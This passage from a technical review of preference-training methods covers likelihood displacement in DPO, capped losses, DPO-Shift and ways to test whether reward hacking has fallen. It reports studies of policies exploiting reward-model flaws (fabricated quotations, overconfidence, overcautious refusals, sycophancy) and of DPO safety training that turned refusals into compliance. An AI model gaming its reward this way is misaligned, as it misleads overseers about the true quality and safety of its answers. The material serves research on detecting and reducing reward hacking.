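Roughly, the first term measures how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, and the second measures how much training on the chosen answer raises its probability. Two identical answers score zero. If H_b points in the same direction as H_a but has 1.5 times the magnitude, the score is +0.5‖H_a‖², and if the two sums are perpendicular, it is −‖H_a‖². High-scoring pairs therefore often have a rejected answer that is longer than the chosen one.

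To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each set. In every model tested, the probability of the chosen answers fell more when the training pairs had higher scores. It rose when the model was trained on the lowest-scoring pairs. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, the dataset behind PCDPO.

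Two more familiar measures failed the same test: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the inner product of the vectors at the end of the two answers. In almost every set of pairs selected with these measures, the probability of the chosen answers went up. The experiment didn't include length ratio or BERT similarity, but there is little reason to expect either to identify the dangerous pairs. For example, a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would tend to have a high CHES score, but their length ratio of 0.67 gives a loose cap of about 10.

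### Refusals that became compliance

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, since DPO has improved many models despite it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a moderate fall in the chosen answers' probability accompanied better summaries, and only a larger fall accompanied worse ones. Displacement is more dangerous in safety training, because probability can move from a refusal to its opposite, a harmful answer.

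Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They trained each model on pairs of its own answers, ranking refusals above non-refusals and using a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3.

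They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which avoids favouring pairs by length. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Less training alone can't explain the rise, because it would only have made the refusal rate fall less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Most of the removed pairs had two refusals or two non-refusals. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer also prevented the fall in refusals, though it increased them less than filtering did.

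Training on a comparison between two refusals can do more harm than good in DPO, but a reward model can learn from the same pair without causing displacement because its scores don't have to sum to one. Giving close pairs extra weight, as NormBT does, would probably make displacement worse in DPO if the weight went to pairs with high CHES scores.

### Why a cap doesn't prevent displacement

PCDPO limits only the difference between the log-ratios. With β = 0.1 and a resting margin of 2.5, both of these outcomes satisfy the cap exactly:

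| Log-ratio of the chosen answer | Log-ratio of the rejected answer | Margin | Change in the chosen answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −15 | 2.5 | 22,000 times higher |
| −10 | −35 | 2.5 | 22,000 times lower |

The loss is the same for both, so it doesn't favour the first. A tighter cap would reduce the total movement but might still be far too loose. In the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", the log-ratios of "No" and "Never" end up 1 apart, which is a margin of 0.1. At that margin, a cap of 5 weakens the push on the pair by less than 2%. IPO has the same weakness, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with it too.

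DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *DPO-Shift* (2025), makes the loss depend on more than the difference. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1:

−ln σ( β · (L_a − f · L_b) ).

Lowering both log-ratios by the same amount now increases the loss. With f = 0.75, the adjusted margin is 2.125 for the first outcome in the table and 1.625 for the second, so the loss is lower for the first, in which the chosen answer became more likely. With f = 0.95, the difference between the two margins shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1.

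Yang and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected answers push the model's parameters in similar directions, a single training step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen answer's probability higher than DPO would. The answers met this condition in 71% of the pairs they checked in UltraFeedback. However, the margin between the two answers is usually smaller than with DPO. Setting f above 1 reverses the effect, and a Llama 3 model trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

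DPO-Shift kept chosen answers more probable than DPO did, as intended. With f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO (lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability). The gains in quality are less certain. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to conversational questions out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 and 6.88 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f, including some that changed during training. Seven beat DPO with Llama 3, the best scoring 6.74, and three beat it with Qwen 2, the best scoring 7.04. Llama 3 with f = 0.95 scored 6.44, slightly below DPO. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge had instructions to favour answers close to the reference answer, which gives an advantage to a method that keeps such answers probable.

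Yang and colleagues motivate DPO-Shift by the similarity of chosen and rejected answers, but they use the same f for every pair. They suggest that future work could choose f for each pair according to whether the two answers push the parameters in similar directions. A developer could combine such a rule with PCDPO, using f to keep the chosen answer probable and the cap to limit the margin. Pairs with very high CHES scores would still be better left out, because training on a preference between two near-identical refusals does little to help a policy that should simply refuse, whatever the value of f.

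## Testing whether reward hacking has fallen

Developers usually judge a constrained reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. This can miss reward hacking, which happens in the answers that a trained policy writes, because the held-out pairs may contain very few answers like those. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to any answer with an invented quotation, and one in 2,000 of the reference policy's answers has one. A test set of 500 pairs holds 1,000 answers, so more likely than not it will contain no such answer, in which case the flaw will not affect accuracy. But if these answers are otherwise typical, then with a drift penalty of β = 0.5 the best policy multiplies their odds by e^6, or about 400, and they make up about 17% of what it writes.

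Real reward models have flaws like this. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers without changing their length. A current reward model from Skywork gave higher scores to answers with a fabricated quotation from a named official, while an AI judge favoured them less. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization finds such flaws because it pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable.

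Accuracy is still enough to rule out a bad reward model. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues describe, Xueru Wen's group trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimized a policy against each and used the other reward models as gold judges. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

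A reward model can also improve with little change in its accuracy. Lingfeng Shen's group gave a reward model extra training on contrasting instructions, which changed its accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting PPO policy significantly more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. PCRM's small gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence for or against a fall in reward hacking.

### Plotting learned and gold reward

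For a better test, the developer should first choose a gold judge, before training begins. Lamparth and colleagues advise against a judge that follows the same specification as the reward, because its scores will tend to rise with the learned reward whether or not the answers improve. A judge that favours long answers is a poor choice for testing a length constraint. Questions with known answers also help, because whether an answer is correct depends little on the judge's preferences.

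The developer then trains one policy against the ordinary reward model and another against the constrained one, saving each policy at regular intervals. Every saved policy answers the same new prompts. The developer plots the average learned reward and the average gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues did for the original curves. Reward hacking shows up where the learned reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked.

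"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" models the gold reward under reinforcement learning as d · (p − q · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. With p = 1 and q = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, or about 20 nats. If a constraint lowers q to 0.35, the peak rises to 2.24 and moves to d = 6.4, or about 41 nats. An improvement should therefore let the policy move further before quality declines, and raise the highest gold reward it reaches.

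### Comparing runs at equal divergence

Comparing final scores can lead to the wrong conclusion even if the gold judge is perfect. The table uses the same curve, with p = 1 and q = 0.4, for two reward models that rank all answers identically. One gives smaller scores, so its policy moves half as far from the reference policy as the other's.

| Length of training | Ordinary rewards: d | Gold reward | Smaller rewards: d | Gold reward |
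|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0.79 | 5 | 1.78 |
| Short | 4 | 1.78 | 2 | 1.45 |

Both policies are on the same curve of gold reward against d and differ only in how far along it they have moved. This is why the smaller rewards seem to have more than doubled the gold reward after long training but reduced it after short training. Comparing gold rewards at the same d removes the difference.

The divergence adds up over tokens, so it depends partly on length. A policy that drifts by 0.1 nats per token has a divergence of 20.4 nats when its answers average 204 tokens and 17 nats when they average 170. The divergence per token is therefore also worth plotting for a method that shortens answers.

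Reward models can be compared fairly in best-of-N selection just by using the same N, so the gains that NormBT and APLOT reported in such tests are more convincing. But best-of-N selection uses only the order of the rewards, not their size, so it can't replace a test with reinforcement learning.

### Controlling for the size of the rewards

Controlling for reward size matters most in tests of capped losses, because a cap tends to shrink the scores, and halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy has a divergence of s²/(2β²), so d = s/(β√2). Halving every reward therefore halves d, as in the table above.

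The next example uses two prompts, each with two answers that the reference policy gives equally often. The first prompt is the earlier question about the Berlin Wall. The reward model scores the padded answer 1.5 higher than the short one, but the gold judge gives the padded answer 0.4 and the short one 1.0. For the second prompt, the reward model scores a correct answer 1.5 higher than a wrong one, and the gold judge gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 0.

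| Reward model | β | Share of padded answers | Share of correct answers | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All rewards halved | 0.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Only the margin for padding halved | 0.5 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0.36 | 0.68 |

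The last two columns are averages over the prompts. Halving all the rewards reduces padding, and a developer who tested only the Berlin Wall question would see the gold reward rise from 0.43 to 0.51. But the policy also gives fewer correct answers, and the ordinary reward model with β = 1 produces the same policy. The selective change is a real improvement, because at a divergence of 0.36 it has a gold reward of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary model.

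To apply this control to a capped reward model, a developer can score the same sample of answers with both reward models and measure the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. Multiplying the ordinary model's rewards by the ratio of the two standard deviations puts both models on the same overall scale. A cap shrinks wide margins more than narrow ones, so no single multiplier can match the two models exactly. A safer test is to train policies with several values of β for each reward model and compare the full curves of gold reward against divergence. If the curves coincide, a larger β could have achieved the same effect as the cap.

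Some training code already rescales the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that when PPO divides rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, the effective drift penalty becomes β times that standard deviation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group of answers, so halving all the rewards has no effect if the drift penalty is separate from the reward. A developer should record the spread of the rewards during training, because it may differ from the spread on a test set.

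Another control tests whether the similarity measure helps. The developer calculates the caps as usual, then shuffles them among the pairs before training. The distribution of caps stays the same, but a pair's cap no longer depends on its own answers. If training with shuffled caps works as well as training with the original ones at equal divergence, the similarity measure has added nothing. Shuffling is a fairer control than drawing new random caps, which may be much tighter or looser on average.

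### Recording length, confidence and sycophancy

A policy's gold score can rise while an unwanted behaviour becomes more common, so the developer should also track specific features of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest adding formatting and hedging words. To measure confidence, a tester can ask the policy for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. To measure sycophancy, the tester can object to a correct answer and see whether the policy abandons it.

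These features often vary together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict instead, they found no reliable link between the verdict and the length of the model's full answer. The length difference is a reason to check for sycophancy after penalizing length, though it doesn't prove that shortening answers makes a model more sycophantic.

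### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when a developer removes one bias from the reward and the policy exploits another instead. They classify corrections by comparing the policies trained before and after each one. They define an unwanted feature as one that makes no difference to average quality once the prompt and the other listed features are known.

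| Outcome | True quality | Unwanted features other than the target |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | Rises | No change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| Silent non-op | Stays the same | No change |

They add a label, audit-distribution sensitivity, for a correction whose outcome depends on the data the developer used to fit it. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human preferences but overcorrect when fitted to an AI judge's.

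Measurements are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. They choose not to correct for testing many features at once. With ten unaffected features and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the errors are independent. A developer who tests many features should expect some false alarms and repeat any surprising result with new training runs.

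If quality falls after a correction, the correction may have been too strong, or it may have removed something useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing the correction at several strengths between zero and full. If a weaker version beats no correction, the full version was too strong. If no strength helps, the corrected feature probably carried information about quality. The equivalent for PCRM is to train with several looser caps, choose among them on one set of prompts, and report results on another.

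### The two theorems

The first theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that a correction can succeed with one reference policy and fail with another even when every test on fixed data, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation between reward and length, gives the same result in both cases. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the data.

The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from that sum. Under the reference policy, each number has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Adding one point of reward per unit of length raises average length by 1/β and changes the average of any other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the reward for length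 reverses these changes.

With β = 1, four reference policies lead to four outcomes. The proof allows any small positive number where the table has 0.1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
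| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test data are the same in all four cases, so no score computed from that data can distinguish the cases. The outcome depends on whether the policy's longer answers tend to be better or worse, and the test data doesn't contain this information.

In the second and third rows of the table, average confidence falls. This is arguably a benefit, because the learned reward had been pushing confidence too high, but the definitions count any change in an unwanted feature as a shift of the bias. A developer should therefore report the direction of each change along with the label.

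This theorem proves only that fixed data can mislead, not that it usually does. It also assumes that the test data differs from the reference policy's answers. If the test data comes from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives, which are also the answers where reward hacking is most likely.

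The second theorem shows that the trained policies' outputs are enough to identify the outcome, provided the tester knows how true quality and every listed feature changed between the two policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the conditions are hard to meet in practice. A tester can measure true quality only through a gold judge, and a feature that nobody listed can still change unnoticed. The comparison also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its prompts and underconfident on the rest.

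This comparison needs only the outputs of two policies, so it also works for DPO and PCRM. The theorem about fixed data applies less directly to them. Lamparth and colleagues prove a version for DPO in which the correction acts on the finished implicit reward. For methods that change the DPO loss, they expect the same conclusion but don't prove it separately.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

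Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate substitution by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies for 600 steps each at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
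| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but at λ = 8 the policies answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and were slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

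The loss of accuracy is well supported, although its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without the penalty. At λ = 4, the interval is 0.47 to 0.57, which overlaps with the interval without the penalty.

The evidence that the policy turned to sounding confident to raise its reward is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to prefer confident answers. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. They used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the trivia answers. They compared the policies after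 the same number of steps, so some of the difference may come from unequal divergence.

Some support comes from an earlier experiment in which Yuchun Miao's group trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and a similar length penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking consisted of overcautious refusals. Miao's group showed this with examples but did not compare refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

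### A published length correction under a second test

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published method for calibrating scores after training. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlations within prompts were less favourable.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before and after | School mathematics, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate against the uncorrected model |
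|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.168, 0.048 | 0.297, 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute for AI | −0.061, −0.099 | 0.030, 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134, −0.065 | 0.022, 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065, −0.138 | −0.005, 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088, −0.228 | −0.024, 0.074 | 51.2% |

The win rates come from best-of-N selection and are adjusted for answer length. The method worked well on the oldest reward model, from OpenAssistant. After correction, the four newer models favoured shorter answers to general instructions and longer answers to mathematics problems. With the Allen Institute's model, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

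The effects on AlpacaEval were small. Two win rates were significantly below 50% and two were significantly above it. The researchers used the method's standard settings for every reward model, and tuning them might have improved the results.

A competing correction, the probe from *One Bias After Another*, moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and raised the win rates of four. But it lowered the Allen Institute model's win rate to 46.2%, the worst result for either method. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed the probe, so a test by another group would be useful.

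### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. None reported enough to establish that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the review's own tests. Another 12 reported that the quality of the trained policy's answers improved but didn't measure the other features that the theorem requires. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the policy's quality changed. None of the 30 measured a trained policy's confidence.

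PCRM isn't among the 30 because the review doesn't cite it. By the same standard, it would belong with the 12, because Zhou and colleagues reported higher win rates after PPO but not the length, confidence or sycophancy of the answers. Falling short of this standard doesn't mean that PCRM or the other methods failed. The standard is demanding, and most of the works predate it.

### Detecting reward hacking during training

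Full evaluations are expensive, so a developer may want a cheaper warning sign of reward hacking between them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for one inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a latent vector, a short list of numbers from which it calculates the score. It is trained to keep information that helps predict preferences and to discard as much other information about the answer as possible.

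The detector measures how unusual an answer's latent vector is compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning. If those vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector z is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The squared distance D² accounts for how widely each number normally varies and which numbers vary together. If the original vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The detector flags an answer when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

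With two uncorrelated latent numbers, for example, the probability is e^(−D²/2). If an answer lies 2 standard deviations from the mean on both numbers, D² is 8 and the probability is 1.8%, so the detector doesn't flag it. If it lies 3 standard deviations away on one number and 2 on the other, D² is 13 and the probability is 0.15%, so the detector flags it.

Miao and colleagues call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability. With that threshold, it should start near 1%, and they interpret a rise during training as worsening reward hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were usually clear outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the original distribution. They propose using the measure to stop training early and to choose training settings.

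However, an outlier is only an unusual answer, so a policy that learned to write much better answers might also produce outliers. The detector can also miss gradual changes. With a single latent number, moving every answer by one standard deviation raises the flagged share from 1% to only about 6%, and the rise is smaller with more latent numbers. A steady increase in padding might therefore go largely unnoticed.

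The detector's results also depend on which reward model supplies the vectors. Two reward models arrange the same answers differently, so a lower share of outliers under a capped reward model wouldn't prove that the policy trained with it was hacking less. To compare policies, a developer should measure them all with the same separate reward model. A developer who uses an ordinary reward model's internal vectors instead of InfoRM's should first check that known examples of reward hacking appear as outliers.

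### Checklist for a capped reward model and a DPO run

| Step | Capped reward model | DPO with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the cap will act | Count the pairs whose margin under the ordinary model exceeds half their cap | Do the same with an ordinary DPO policy trained at the same β |
| Train the controls | Use the ordinary loss, one fixed cap and shuffled caps | Use ordinary DPO, one fixed cap and shuffled caps |
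| Control for size | Match the spread of scores within prompts, then try several values of β | Try several values of β with ordinary DPO; there are no separate rewards to rescale |
| Increase the optimization | Run best-of-N with rising N, then save policies throughout reinforcement learning | Save policies throughout training, including early in the first pass through the data |
| Plot the curves | Plot learned and gold reward against divergence | Plot gold reward against divergence; the implicit reward changes with the policy |
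| Measure the answers | Record length, stated confidence, sycophancy, formatting and accuracy on questions with known answers | Record the same features, plus the probability of the chosen answers and the refusal rate on unsafe prompts |
| Monitor training | Track outliers with one fixed reward model | Do the same, and watch for a sudden fall in the probability of the chosen answers |
| Repeat the test | Use several random seeds and at least two reference policies from different model families | Use several random seeds and at least two starting models from different families |
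| Decide | Credit the cap if gold reward is higher at equal divergence, by more than the variation between seeds, and no recorded feature has become worse | Apply the same rule, and check that probability hasn't moved to answers worse than the chosen ones |
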